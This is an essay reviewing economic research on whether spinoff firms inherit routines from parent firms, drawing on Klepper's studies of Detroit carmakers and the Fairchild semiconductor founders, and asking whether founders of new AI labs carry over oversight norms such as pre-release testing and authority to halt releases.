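# Spinoff firms and the routines they inherit from parent firms, from automobiles to AI labs

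## What founders can carry from one firm to the next

A spinoff is a new firm whose founder previously worked for another firm in the same industry. Its parent firm is the one where its main founder last worked. Diamond Rubber, an early example, started in Akron, Ohio, in 1894 as a spinoff of B.F. Goodrich, which made bicycle tires and other rubber goods. Both became leading makers of car tires, and Goodrich bought Diamond in 1912. Researchers also call such firms "spinouts", "spawn" or, as Phillips does in a study of Silicon Valley law firms, "progeny". The business press also uses "spinoff" for a division that a company sets up as a separate legal entity. In that case the parent creates the new firm, rather than founders who have left the parent.

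Furlan and Grandinetti (2018), in *Can routines be inherited?*, summarize research showing that spinoffs outperform other new firms and that leading firms have more and better spinoffs than weak firms do. The usual explanation is that founders take their old employer's ways of working with them. If so, they may also take practices that don't make money. Former staff of AI companies now start their own, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose founders came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether such founders also bring the practices people use to keep a check on AI, but older industries offer some evidence.

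### Routines and oversight norms

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter supplied much of the vocabulary in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They defined routines as "regular and predictable behavior patterns of firms". In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues identify three roles that Nelson and Winter give routines. Routines act like genes because they affect which firms survive. They serve as a firm's memory because a firm keeps its knowledge by using it. They also act as truces, in which people with different interests settle on a way of working and stop fighting over it.

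In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*, Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter (2005) describe a routine as having two parts. One resembles a recipe, and the other is the way a firm divides work among people and coordinates them. They also insist that a routine is what staff actually do, not what their managers want them to do, so a written procedure that everyone ignores is not a routine.

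An oversight norm is an accepted practice that lets people check, delay or stop what an AI system or its developer does. At frontier AI labs, the companies that train models among the most capable of the day, these norms can include testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release and giving someone the authority to halt the release if the tests go badly. They can also include having people review the actions of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and having outside experts test the model or examine the developer's evidence.

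Several of these appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, which is a published document in which a developer sets out which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. One of its thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work inside the company, search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and have outsiders review some of its risk reports. The first version, from 2023, contained a stronger commitment to halting work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic then committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

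A spinoff has no routines on the day it starts, according to Furlan and Grandinetti. Its founders must rely on memory, since they can no longer consult the parent's working version of a routine. They remember a general picture of how the routine goes, and the more widely the parent's staff shared that picture, the more likely it is to survive the move. But some of the skill lies in habits that people cannot describe. In one of the paper's examples, assembly workers change the order of their steps when a part is made of wood instead of plastic, and would probably leave this out if asked to explain the job. Furlan and Grandinetti argue that where habits have grown beyond the shared picture in this way, a spinoff can inherit the routine only if the whole team leaves together.

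This argument is theoretical and they did not test it, but it fits oversight norms uncomfortably well. A founder can remember that the old lab ran a set of tests before each release, but the knowledge of when an odd result deserves another week of work may be spread across a dozen people who stayed behind. The founder also leaves the truce behind. They remember that the safety team could delay a launch, but the new firm may have no safety team and nobody in a position to insist on a delay.

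### Competence, technical choices and norms

Founders may carry three sorts of thing, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Competence is how well a firm performs, which researchers usually measure by its survival, size or market share. In the model of Steven Klepper, the economist who did most to establish the field, spinoffs inherit competence from their parents. Technical choices are what a firm makes and how it makes it. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, examined every firm that entered the laser industry through 1994 and concluded that spinoffs inherit knowledge from their parents "that shapes their nature at birth". Norms govern how a firm treats people or checks their work, such as whom it promotes, who may question a decision and who can stop a product from going out.

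There is direct evidence that founders carry practices and culture as well as skill. *Falling Not Far from the Tree*, which combines a survey with register data, finds that a spinoff's practices overlap with its parent's almost 10% more than with those of other established firms, a real but modest difference. The practices that moved most readily were clearly defined and suited a start-up's needs. A rule that no model ships without a fixed set of tests is clearly defined, but a company of eight people racing to its first product may not think the rule suits its needs.

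Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, come closer to measuring norms. They took US technology start-ups from Crunchbase, a company database, and used software to identify elements of each firm's culture in employee reviews on Glassdoor. The start-ups had taken on elements of the culture at their founders' previous employers. A firm's early culture also tends to last. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues found that firms with strong or weak cultures mostly stay that way over the following decade, and they trace most of the variation between firms to the period around founding.

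Norms are still the hard case, because a norm can cost a firm money without improving its product. Better engineering pays for itself, but delaying a release loses sales now, and any accident it prevents may well have harmed someone outside the firm. So a spinoff may inherit a norm and then lose it under competition. Anthropic gave this sort of reason for dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The size of the cost matters a good deal. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost, but it doubted that any company could do the same with the safeguards it had planned for more capable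 models.

Competition may not eliminate a costly practice. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that market selection leaves firms behaving as if they maximised profit, whatever goes on inside them. Winter tested this argument with formal models in his doctoral thesis and found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, as he reports in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016). Vermeulen (2018), in *A basic theory of inheritance*, argues that even a practice that shortens the life of every firm using it can persist. For this to happen, the practice must be falsely associated with success, its true effects must be somewhat uncertain, and it must spread to new firms faster than it causes firms to fail.

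The harmful practices Vermeulen describes last because managers believe in them. Their benefits show early, while the damage comes late or stays hidden. Oversight norms are less likely to last this way because their costs show early. A norm might still survive because it came from a prestigious lab, since firms copy successful firms rather indiscriminately. It might also win customers who want a careful supplier, in which case it pays for itself and competition gives the firm no reason to drop it.

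### A measure of inheritance

Inheritance, in the strict sense, means that a spinoff is more likely to have a trait because its parent had it and the founder carried it over. To measure this, let q1 be the probability that a spinoff has the trait when its parent had it, and q0 the probability when its parent did not. The larger the gap q1 − q0, the more the parent matters. If the two are equal, the parent makes no difference, however common the trait is.

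If a share p of one generation of firms has the trait, and every firm has the same number of spinoffs, the share in the next generation is

q1 × p + q0 × (1 − p).

In a hypothetical industry, a spinoff has a trait with probability q1 = 0.7 if its parent has it and q0 = 0.2 if its parent lacks it. If all first-generation firms have the trait, 70% of their spinoffs have it. The share falls to 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 55% in the next generation and 47.5% in the one after that, and eventually settles at q0 / (1 − q1 + q0) = 40%. At that level, 12% of new firms lack the trait although their parents had it, and another 12% have it although their parents lacked it, so the share stays constant.

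Even with a 70% chance of passing the trait on, most of the original lead is gone after three generations. The 40% doesn't depend on the first generation's share, so an industry in which no firm had the trait at the start would climb to the same figure. If q0 were zero, so that firms could get the trait only from their parents, the shares would be 70%, 49%, 34.3% and so on, falling towards zero.

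To add competition, suppose that firms with the trait produce a fifth fewer spinoffs than firms without it. With the same q1 and q0, the trait's share settles at about 35% instead of 40%. In this example, the loss of the trait at each founding lowers its share far more than competition does. Competition would have the larger effect in a harsher market, or in one that pushed firms to drop the trait after founding, which amounts to a lower q1.

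Estimating q0 requires spinoffs whose parents lacked the trait, and these can be scarce. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first one in 2023. Every firm founded since then by people leaving one of those three labs had a parent with a framework, so counting how many of these firms have one gives q1 but no q0 to compare it with. The result also depends on whether one counts published frameworks, which are easy to find and copy, or the behaviour behind them, which Becker and colleagues would call the routine. A founder might bring either one without the other.

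### Other reasons for a match

Even a large gap between q1 and q0 does not prove inheritance, because at least four other processes can make a spinoff resemble its parent. Furlan and Grandinetti complain that researchers who study spinoffs mostly assume that routines transfer, then treat the success of spinoffs as proof.

A spinoff may resemble its parent because of sorting. People who already favour a practice choose employers that have it, and they would have set up their own firms the same way without working there. Li and colleagues report suggestive evidence that firms and employees match on values. To separate sorting from inheritance, researchers would need to know what founders believed before they joined the parent, which they seldom do. They can use timing instead, because founders who joined before the parent adopted a practice did not come for it. If founders inherit practices,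 those who stayed to see the new one in use should carry it to their own firms more often than those who left just before. Ahn and Greve predicted that culture passes on more strongly when the founder spent longer at the parent, as it would if founders learned it on the job. But people who fit in also stay longer, so a link with tenure would not rule out sorting.

Selection also occurs at entry, when people leave the parent to found firms. They are not a random draw from the parent's staff, and not all of them find the money to open. Able founders may come from good firms because good firms hired able people. If investors back only those whose plans look like the parent's, the new firms will resemble it even when most leavers had other ideas. Selection can also hide inheritance. In a sample of Danish organisations, Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2020), in *Variation in organizational practices*,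 found larger differences in strategic orientation where the founder had disagreed with the former employer about strategy. Comparing founders with similar colleagues who stayed would help separate selection from inheritance. Studying founders who had to leave because the parent closed would also help, since they did not choose when to leave and their employer did not single them out.

Parent and spinoff often share an environment, too, selling to the same customers under the same laws, often in the same city. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so two such developers may both have one because the law requires it. A law that everyone obeys raises q1 and q0 together until the gap between them disappears. The remedy is to compare the spinoff with unrelated firms in the same place and year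 as well as with its parent, much as *Falling Not Far from the Tree* does with other established firms. Unusual traits are the most informative, because a start-up that shares a habit with its parent and almost nobody else probably did not get it from its surroundings. Ahn and Greve also found that how atypical the parent's culture was affected how strongly it passed on.

A spinoff can also share a practice with its parent because it copied the practice from another firm. Vermeulen notes that firms unsure what to do look at competitors, neighbours and companies with which they share directors. A spinoff can also learn from other firms by hiring their workers. When Bangladesh's garment industry took off in the 1980s, new firms recruited workers from Desh Garments, a pioneer whose staff had trained in South Korea, to set up their production lines, and so learned its methods without having a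 founder from Desh. Dates help to tell copying from inheritance. A practice is more likely to have come from the founder if the spinoff had it in its first months, before its rivals did, than if it arrived three years later, just after a competitor announced it. Details help too, because a spinoff that keeps its parent's odd wording, or a step that only made sense in the parent's old building, is unlikely to have taken the practice from anyone else.

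## Automobiles: Olds Motor Works and the Detroit spinoffs

American firms began selling cars in 1895. None of the 69 companies that entered the industry between 1895 and 1900 started in or near Detroit. Olds Motor Works, already a successful engine maker, became the first Detroit-area entrant in 1901. It built 425 cars that year, according to *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001), and by 1905 it had 26% of the American market. General Motors bought it in 1908.

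Olds had seven spinoffs in its few years as an independent carmaker, and three of them produced leading makes of car. Klepper (2009) found in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* that no firm had more, although Buick and its owner General Motors had as many over a longer period. A writer in 1916 called Ransom Olds, who led the firm, the "schoolmaster of motordom". The next six firms on Klepper's list of parents were Buick, Cadillac, Ford, Maxwell-Briscoe, Northern and Hupp, and all six had some tie to Olds. Two of Olds's subcontractors, Leland and Faulconer and the Dodge Brothers, played a large part in the early success of Cadillac and Ford, respectively. Another subcontractor, Benjamin Briscoe, put up the first money for Buick. Jonathan Maxwell co-founded Northern, an Olds spinoff, and later Maxwell-Briscoe. Robert Hupp worked for Olds and then Ford before starting his own company.

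Only some of these ties count as inheritance in the strict sense. A subcontractor may learn a great deal from a demanding customer without ever having worked there, and an investor who knows the trade doesn't necessarily bring any routines. Much of Olds's influence on Detroit probably spread through suppliers as well as through former employees who founded their own firms.

Detroit quickly became the center of the American car industry. Firms in the Detroit area, which Klepper defines as the part of Michigan within 100 miles of the city, made 58% of American cars in 1905, 65% in 1910 and 85% in 1925. The number of American carmakers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, even as the industry's output grew enormously. With so many failures, Klepper could study which kinds of firm survived and whom their founders had worked for.

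### Tracing the founders

Klepper started from a list, published in 1968, of every make of car that American firms had sold to the public. From it he identified 725 companies that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966, and he ran his tests on the 714 that had entered by 1925. He looked up what each firm or its founders had done before, mostly in the *Standard Catalog of American Automobiles*, which briefly describes each company's origins.

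He sorted the 714 firms into 224 diversifiers, 142 spinoffs and 348 other startups. A diversifier was an existing company that added cars to its products, or a new one whose founder had headed a company in another line of business. The most common backgrounds were carriages and wagons (65 firms), bicycles (26) and engines (22). The founders of the 348 other startups had neither worked for a carmaker nor run another company.

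Klepper recorded another carmaker as a secondary parent if the spinoff's main founder had worked there before joining the main parent, or if a second founder had come from there. When the catalogue did not make clear whether a person it named had founded a company or only held an important job there, he generally counted the company as a spinoff. These companies tended to be short-lived, so including them should, if anything, make spinoffs look worse. A few people took part in two spinoffs in quick succession after a long spell at one firm. For them, Klepper named the long-term employer, not the most recent one, as the parent of both spinoffs. That is sensible if founders learn slowly on the job, but it also builds a little of the theory into the data.

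### Klepper's heredity model

In the model, firms come in two types, high competence and low competence, and keep their type for life. High-competence firms are larger and more profitable. Where a firm's founders come from decides which type it can be:

- A startup whose founder has no experience of the industry always has low competence.
- A diversifier can have high competence only if it had high competence in its old industry, and even then only with some probability, which is greater when the old industry is closely related to the new one.
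- A spinoff can have high competence only if its parent does, and then with probability ps.

A weak parent therefore never has a strong spinoff, but a strong parent may have strong or weak ones, depending on whether the founders manage to use their experience.

Klepper assumes that every carmaker has the same number of senior people who might leave to found their own, and that each has the same chance of considering it in any year. A potential founder then calculates the expected profit, which is a fixed amount for the new firm's type (ΠH for high competence or ΠL for low) plus a random amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and +½. The founder goes ahead if the total is zero or more, so the probability of entry for either type is its fixed profit plus ½.

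Suppose that ΠH is 0.3 and ΠL is −0.2, so that a potential high-competence firm enters with probability 0.8 and a low-competence one with probability 0.3. Let ps be 0.5. The probability that a potential spinoff of a strong parent enters is then

ps × (ΠH + ½) + (1 − ps) × (ΠL + ½) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

For a weak parent it is 0.3, because all its potential spinoffs have low competence. Strong firms therefore have nearly twice as many spinoffs as weak ones, even though both start with the same number of potential founders.

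The spinoffs that open are also better, on average, than the ones people considered. Of 100 potential founders at strong firms, 50 would run a high-competence company, and 40 of them go ahead. The other 50 would run a low-competence company, and 15 of them go ahead. High-competence firms therefore make up 40 of the 55 entrants, or 73%, compared with 50% of the potential firms. A researcher who sees only the firms that opened would overstate how reliably competence passes from parent to spinoff, because most people with poor prospects stayed in their jobs and do not appear in the catalogue.

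Selection at entry cannot produce the whole pattern in this model. If every potential founder had a 25% chance of running a high-competence firm, regardless of employer, screening at entry would raise the share to 47% among entrants from both strong and weak parents. A gap can appear only if potential founders at strong firms have a higher chance (ps) than those at weak firms.

But the model doesn't explain why ps is high. Klepper argues for inheritance, meaning that founders learn more at better firms. The cause might instead be sorting, meaning that better firms hire people who would have run a good company anyway. The equations above are the same in either case, so both explanations predict the same entry rates, sizes and survival, and no test of this model can distinguish them.

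To model survival, Klepper adds a yearly shock that raises a firm's profit by a fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it unchanged. A firm closes if its profit drops below zero. In the worked example, high-competence firms start with profits spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and low-competence firms with profits between 0 and 0.3. If the shock is 0.1, one bad year can close 12.5% of high-competence entrants and 33% of low-competence ones. It can also close 18% of new spinoffs from strong parents and 33% of those from weak parents.

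Klepper's model also assumes that founders set up where they already live, and that location itself gives a firm no advantage. If a single strong firm happens to start in a region with no other carmakers, its spinoffs and their spinoffs will gradually fill the region with strong firms, while other places have mostly weak ones. The rival view is that being near other carmakers raises profits, for example through a pool of skilled workers or good local suppliers. In that case, every kind of firm in the cluster should enter more often and last longer, including diversifiers and startups with no experience of cars. In Klepper's model, only the spinoffs should do better, because only they had strong parents.

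### Entry, size and survival

Spinoffs made up 48% of the 112 firms that entered in the Detroit area, compared with 15% of entrants elsewhere. Spinoffs tended to locate near their parent firms, as Klepper had assumed. Of the 54 Detroit spinoffs, 49 had Detroit parents, and only 10 of the 59 spinoffs of Detroit firms located elsewhere.

Klepper pooled 7,762 firm-years to see which firms had the most spinoffs, counting each firm from the year before it began production to five years after it stopped. A firm that had recently produced a leading make had about 2.8 times the odds of a spinoff in a given year, and the odds were higher by a further factor of about 2.5 for firms that had produced the top two makes. Spinoffs were also more common around the time another company bought the firm. These results fit the model, in which strong firms have more spinoffs.

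Detroit firms had spinoffs at about 2.77 times the rate of firms elsewhere, even after Klepper controlled for a firm's success, its age and any recent takeover. Being in Detroit mattered about as much as producing a leading make. Klepper's theory predicted that location would make no difference after these controls. He accepted that the result contradicted his theory and was consistent with the view that clusters make firms more profitable. He also suggested other causes: the law on non-compete agreements, the example of colleagues who had left and done well, and local people who knew how to organise and finance a new company. His controls may also have been too coarse, since two yes-or-no measures of success leave out a lot of what made one carmaker better than another.

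This failure concerns the number of spinoffs, so it doesn't contradict the idea that good parents have good spinoffs. But something other than the parents' quality was encouraging people in Detroit to start car companies, and it could also have helped those companies later.

Detroit's spinoffs were more likely to start large. Among the firms whose initial capital Klepper found in a trade directory, 17.3% of Detroit spinoffs began with at least $300,000, compared with 4.4% of spinoffs elsewhere and a similar share of startups. Of the Detroit spinoffs, 8 of the 30 with a leading carmaker as their parent started at that size, compared with 1 of the 22 others. These groups are small, and the difference between them narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). The directory also omitted about half of the startups outside Detroit, and Klepper assumed in his significance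 tests that the missing firms were small.

Klepper's best-known results are about survival. He estimated each firm's hazard of exit, the chance that a firm still making cars stops in a given year. He did not count a takeover as a failure. On average, Detroit firms had a 32% lower hazard than firms elsewhere.

When Klepper then accounted for where each firm came from, he found that only spinoffs had a Detroit advantage. Diversifiers and startups in Detroit had the same hazard as those elsewhere, whereas Detroit's spinoffs had a hazard 55% below that of spinoffs elsewhere. A simple cluster advantage does not easily explain this, because it should have helped the diversifiers and startups too. He considered whether higher wages and prices in Detroit had cancelled the benefits of being there, but they would then be expected to cancel the spinoffs' advantage as well.

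Outside Detroit, spinoffs from carmakers had a 34% lower hazard than startups, about the same as the 37% reduction for ordinary diversifiers. Diversifiers that had made carriages, bicycles or engines did better than both, with a hazard about 56% below that of startups. A founder could apparently learn more of what mattered by running a good engine works than by working for an average car company.

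In the last step, Klepper separated out spinoffs that came from leading firms and entered at large sizes. Nine had a leading parent and at least $300,000 in capital, and their hazard of exit was 87% lower than that of otherwise similar spinoffs. Another 24 had somewhat less capital or a looser connection to a leading firm, and their hazard was 43% lower. After he accounted for these two groups, the advantage of Detroit spinoffs shrank to 23%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

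The group has only nine firms, and the standard error on the 87% figure implies a plausible range of roughly 62% to 95%. The advantage was therefore large, but the leftover 23% could also be real. Defining the group by its capital creates another problem. A founder from Cadillac or Ford could presumably raise money more easily than an unknown, and a well-financed company can survive mistakes that would close a poor one. Some of the 87% may therefore reflect investors' faith in a famous employer rather than what the founder learned there.

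All of these tests measure competence. Klepper's theory also assumes that spinoffs inherit other traits. He had no data to test this for cars, but he and two colleagues found support for it in integrated circuits. The car results don't show whether the founders who left Olds or Ford organised their factories, treated their workers or tested their products the way those firms did.

### Engines made in-house

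*Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration and Entrant Survival* (Argyres and Mostafa, 2012) examines whether new carmakers built their own engines or bought them from specialists. Many early carmakers only assembled parts that others had made. The engine was the most expensive component and the one that advertisements emphasized, with claims about the mountains a car could climb. Carmakers built the engines for about 47% of their models themselves in 1917, and for 81% by 1931.

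The study covers 64 of the 72 firms known to have entered the industry between 1917 and 1931. Argyres and Mostafa used Klepper's data on parentage to compare spinoffs whose parents built engines with spinoffs whose parents bought them, and with firms that had no parent in the industry. They controlled for engine power, the number of engine suppliers, the firm's location and the parent's success, among other factors. A spinoff whose parent built engines was 47% more likely to build its own than a firm with no parent.

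Comparing spinoffs of parents that built engines with spinoffs of parents that did not is a better test of inheritance, which q1 − q0 measures, because both groups had founders who knew the industry. Spinoffs of engine-building parents were again more likely to build engines, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07 in one of the main estimates), roughly as expected when a sample of 64 firms is divided by parentage.

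Henry Leland is their clearest example. He designed the engine of the first Cadillac and later oversaw the company's V-8. In 1917 he quarrelled with William Durant, the head of General Motors, who would not let Cadillac build aircraft engines for the war. Leland left with his son, who had also worked on the V-8, and founded Lincoln, which made aircraft engines and then luxury cars with a new V-8. The two had developed Cadillac's V-8 together and then developed Lincoln's, which is close to the team move that Furlan and Grandinetti thought necessary to transfer some routines.

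Leland's case also shows how hard it is to rule out sorting. Before Cadillac made its name, he was a partner in Leland and Faulconer, the Olds subcontractor, so he was an accomplished engineer well before he took the job where he is supposed to have inherited his knowledge. People who love designing engines will look for work at firms that build them, and will want to build them at their own firms too. Argyres and Mostafa control for the parent's market share and how long it survived, which addresses the concern that good firms attract good people, but not the possibility that engineers choose an employer for its engines.

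A founder may carry an excellent practice out of a failing firm, as Fred and Augie Duesenberg did. They designed engines for Mason, an Iowa carmaker with disappointing sales and repeated changes of ownership, then left and in 1913 formed their own company around a similar design. Duesenberg became one of the most admired names in American cars. Mason's management was poor but its engines were good, and the brothers could take the engine design without the management. Their success doesn't fit Klepper's model, in which a weak parent cannot have a strong spinoff.

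Argyres and Mostafa repeated the analysis for ignitions, transmissions, steering, clutches and frames, and found no evidence that a spinoff was more likely to make any of these parts if its parent had. With so few firms, they might have missed a modest effect. But they had expected the engine to be different, because a carmaker's reputation depended on it and engineers had to design it closely together with the parts around it. If that is the right explanation, founders carry over the practices they think will determine whether the product succeeds, and make new decisions about the rest. An AI company that regards pre-release testing as peripheral to its product might then decide how to test without following the practices of its founders' old lab.

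Inheriting engine-building from a parent helped a spinoff survive only in the more expensive part of the market. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, had half of all American sales by 1919 and was driving competitors out of the cheapest segment. Spinoffs that had inherited engine-building and sold well above the average price outlived every other group. Firms without a parent also did well if they built engines and sold at those prices, though less so. Argyres and Mostafa found no survival advantage for spinoffs that had inherited engine-building but sold at lower prices. They caution that their data link engine-building, higher prices and survival but cannot prove that a firm's own engines allowed it to charge more.

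Engines are therefore a rather favourable example for anyone hoping that norms will last, because the engine a founder insisted on building also gave customers a reason to buy the car.

### The dispute over Detroit

Several researchers doubt that spinoffs explain the car industry's concentration in Detroit as well as Klepper thought. Their argument is mostly about geography, but it also matters for inheritance because Klepper's evidence that successful parents had successful spinoffs comes from the same firms.

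Pillai, in *Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, raises three objections to Klepper's account of how Detroit rose. Klepper relied mainly on firms' survival and neglected the number of cars each made. Some of the important companies he counted as spinoffs may not have been. And because he followed firms for decades, events late in the industry's history may have affected his explanation of Detroit's rise. Pillai argues that the city led the industry by 1903 and was its undisputed hub by 1910, because several firms there had worked out how to manufacture cars by launching them and learning from the results.

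Klepper's published market shares, which are based on output, match Pillai's timing and strengthen the objection. In 1905 Detroit firms had 58% of the market, and Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick accounted for 52 of those 58 percentage points. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, attributes the industry's concentration to these four early successes and the many spinoffs that employees founded after disagreements inside them. But if the four already dominated the market by 1905, Detroit's initial lead came from wherever they got their own abilities, and their spinoffs can explain only what followed. By 1910 Olds had dropped out of the leading group, and the other three had 41 of Detroit's 65 points. Most of the rest belonged to newer companies such as Brush, Hupp and Hudson, and Klepper classifies nearly all the later Detroit leaders as spinoffs.

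Klepper's split of his survival data at 1920 addresses the worry about late outcomes more directly. Detroit firms already had a 28% lower hazard in the earlier period, and a 44% lower hazard afterwards. He did not report the same split for spinoffs alone.

Pillai's doubt about which firms count as spinoffs is harder to settle. Klepper classified unclear cases as spinoffs, which probably weakened the evidence for his theory overall, since those firms tended to fail early. But the 87% figure depends on nine firms, and reclassifying two or three prominent ones could change it considerably.

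Cabral, Wang and Xu (2013), in *Competitors, Complementors, Parents and Places*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They used data on 775 carmakers and on the industries and raw materials around them to fit a model of entry and exit to the geography of the industry. Then they removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the fit became. Spinoffs accounted for 29% of the total contribution, the local carriage and wagon trade for 41%, and local supplies of materials such as iron and lumber for 22%. But the carriage makers had settled where iron and lumber were plentiful. Allowing for that raised the share of local materials to 50% and of spinoffs to 34%, and lowered the share of carriages to 13%. Merely having other carmakers nearby contributed nothing.

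Durant's career illustrates the argument that carriage works and lumber made Michigan a good place to build cars. Before he founded General Motors, he ran the Durant-Dort Carriage Company in Flint, Michigan, the largest maker of horse-drawn vehicles in the country. Klepper replied in *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc* (2007) that Detroit had been an unlikely place for a car industry to flourish, and that success there was limited to the spinoffs. The timing gives his reply some support, since 69 firms had started elsewhere before Olds began. If Michigan's existing industries had been such an advantage, someone would probably have started making cars there sooner.

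The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cabral and colleagues found that places with more carriage workers had more new carmakers that were not spinoffs, but found no sign that carriage workers or local materials helped carmakers survive. Klepper's strongest evidence concerns survival. The carriage trade may well have influenced where people started car companies, while a founder's previous employer influenced which ones lasted. Boschma (2015) presents spinoffs and regional advantages as alternatives in the title of a reappraisal of Klepper's work, *Do spinoff dynamics or agglomeration externalities drive industry clustering?*, but for cars the two explanations seem compatible.

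Neither side has explained why Detroit had so many spinoffs. Cabral and colleagues also found that Detroit firms were much more likely than firms elsewhere to have spinoffs, even in their fullest estimates, which control for carriages, materials, population, income and related firms.

Cabral and colleagues grouped carmakers into families, each made up of a parent, its spinoffs and their spinoffs. A firm was less likely to close if it had successful relatives in the same region, but successful relatives in other regions made no detectable difference. Spinoffs far from their families did no better than firms whose founders had no relevant experience. They conclude that "nurture trumps nature". Of their results, the one on distance is the hardest to explain by inheritance, because competence that a founder takes from the parent should still work 300 miles away. An advantage that disappears with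 distance suggests continuing help from nearby relatives, such as business connections or shared know-how.

Founders might also have moved away because their prospects were poor. Cabral and colleagues examined the motives behind every spinoff in the three largest families and found no systematic link between motive and location. The statistical evidence is weaker. Few spinoffs moved away, so the estimates for distant relatives are imprecise. When the analysis counts all relatives instead of only the successful ones, the effects of near and distant relatives are too close to tell apart.

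A bigger problem is that Cabral and colleagues included the firm itself when they counted its successful relatives. A carmaker that became a leader therefore had at least one successful "relative" in its own region, and leading carmakers naturally lasted longer. Part of the apparent benefit of having successful relatives nearby must be the firm's own success. They report that when they controlled for whether a firm was ever a leader, their results kept the same direction but became statistically weaker.

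## Semiconductors: Fairchild and the firms its employees founded

Klepper's car data show how long a founder's company lasted but very little about how the founder ran it. Historians know far more about the founders of semiconductor firms, many of whom gave interviews and left letters, notebooks and progress reports. The industry's first important product was the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier. Three scientists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented it in 1947. Most early makers used germanium, which silicon later replaced. The integrated circuit, which went on sale in 1961, combined several transistors and other components in one device.

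Nobody made transistors in what is now Silicon Valley before 1955. Klepper found that by 1980, companies based there had 48% of the American semiconductor industry's sales. Most of the leading ones had founders who came from Fairchild Semiconductor.

### From Shockley's laboratory to Fairchild

William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, opened a laboratory in Mountain View, California, in 1955. According to Laws (2017), in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, he hired talented young scientists and engineers and trained them to work with silicon, but his paranoid and abrasive management soon turned them against him. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, gives examples. Shockley briefly barred Jean Hoerni, a brilliant experimentalist, from the laboratory and had him do routine calculations in a rented apartment. He fired people without warning in front of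 the whole group. He also set aside silicon transistors in favour of his own four-layer diode, which was hard to make and had few customers.

A group of his staff, including Hoerni and Gordon Moore, asked the laboratory's backer to replace him. When that failed, they looked for a company that would hire them as a group, until the bankers they had approached told them to start their own. Robert Noyce joined them as the eighth member. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast military contractor, put up $1.38 million, and the eight founded Fairchild Semiconductor in September 1957.

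The eight kept working in silicon, which they had used at Shockley's laboratory, one of the few places in the country that worked with it. They also kept much of his technique. Under Shockley they had practised diffusion, heating a semiconductor with chosen impurities that seep into it and change how it conducts, and had built experimental silicon transistors. They rejected the diode and Shockley's management. A former colleague told Berlin that they could have made the silicon transistor under Shockley "as easy as falling off a log" if he had let them. They had transistors on sale at Fairchild within about five months.

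The eight left as a team, which Furlan and Grandinetti thought was necessary to transfer some routines. But coming from Shockley's laboratory did not guarantee success; as Berlin comments, "corporate genealogy is not destiny". Dean Knapic, another Shockley employee, left a few months after the eight to found Knapic Electro-Physics, which did poorly.

Much of what later firms took from Fairchild originated there rather than with Shockley. In 1959 Hoerni invented the planar process, which protects a chip with a layer of glass and let manufacturers make transistors in large batches instead of by hand. Noyce then ran metal connections over the glass to join components, and this became Fairchild's integrated circuit.

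Fairchild was also an informal company, with little regard for rank. The Computer History Museum traces this to Hewlett-Packard, an older electronics firm nearby whose managers regularly walked around and talked to staff. The museum offers no evidence for the link, and working for Shockley was reason enough to want a different sort of boss. Berlin gives a more specific account of quality control, in which a contract with Autonetics, a military customer, required Fairchild to document its manufacturing processes and build special high-reliability production lines. Fairchild therefore got some of its checks on its own work from a buyer who could refuse the product, rather than from its founders' old employer.

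### What the founders of National, Intel and AMD took with them

Fairchild grew quickly and began to have trouble turning research into products. Its researchers worked in Palo Alto and its factory was in Mountain View. Processes that worked at one site failed at the other, often because of contamination, but nobody understood the reasons at the time. Relations between the sites became so poor that the Palo Alto staff accused their colleagues of taking their paper and pencils. The company led the industry in research on metal oxide semiconductor (MOS) devices, which eventually allowed engineers to fit far more transistors on a chip. But it once announced that an MOS transistor would soon be on the market, and three weeks later had to say that the device was still in the laboratory.

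Staff also resented the firm's owner, Fairchild Camera and Instrument. It had made the eight founders rich by buying them out in 1959, but later employees gained little by comparison. In 1965 it granted options on 5,300 shares, less than half a share for each of its about 11,500 employees. Grants rose to 73,400 shares in 1966 and 215,525 in 1967, but by then senior people were leaving.

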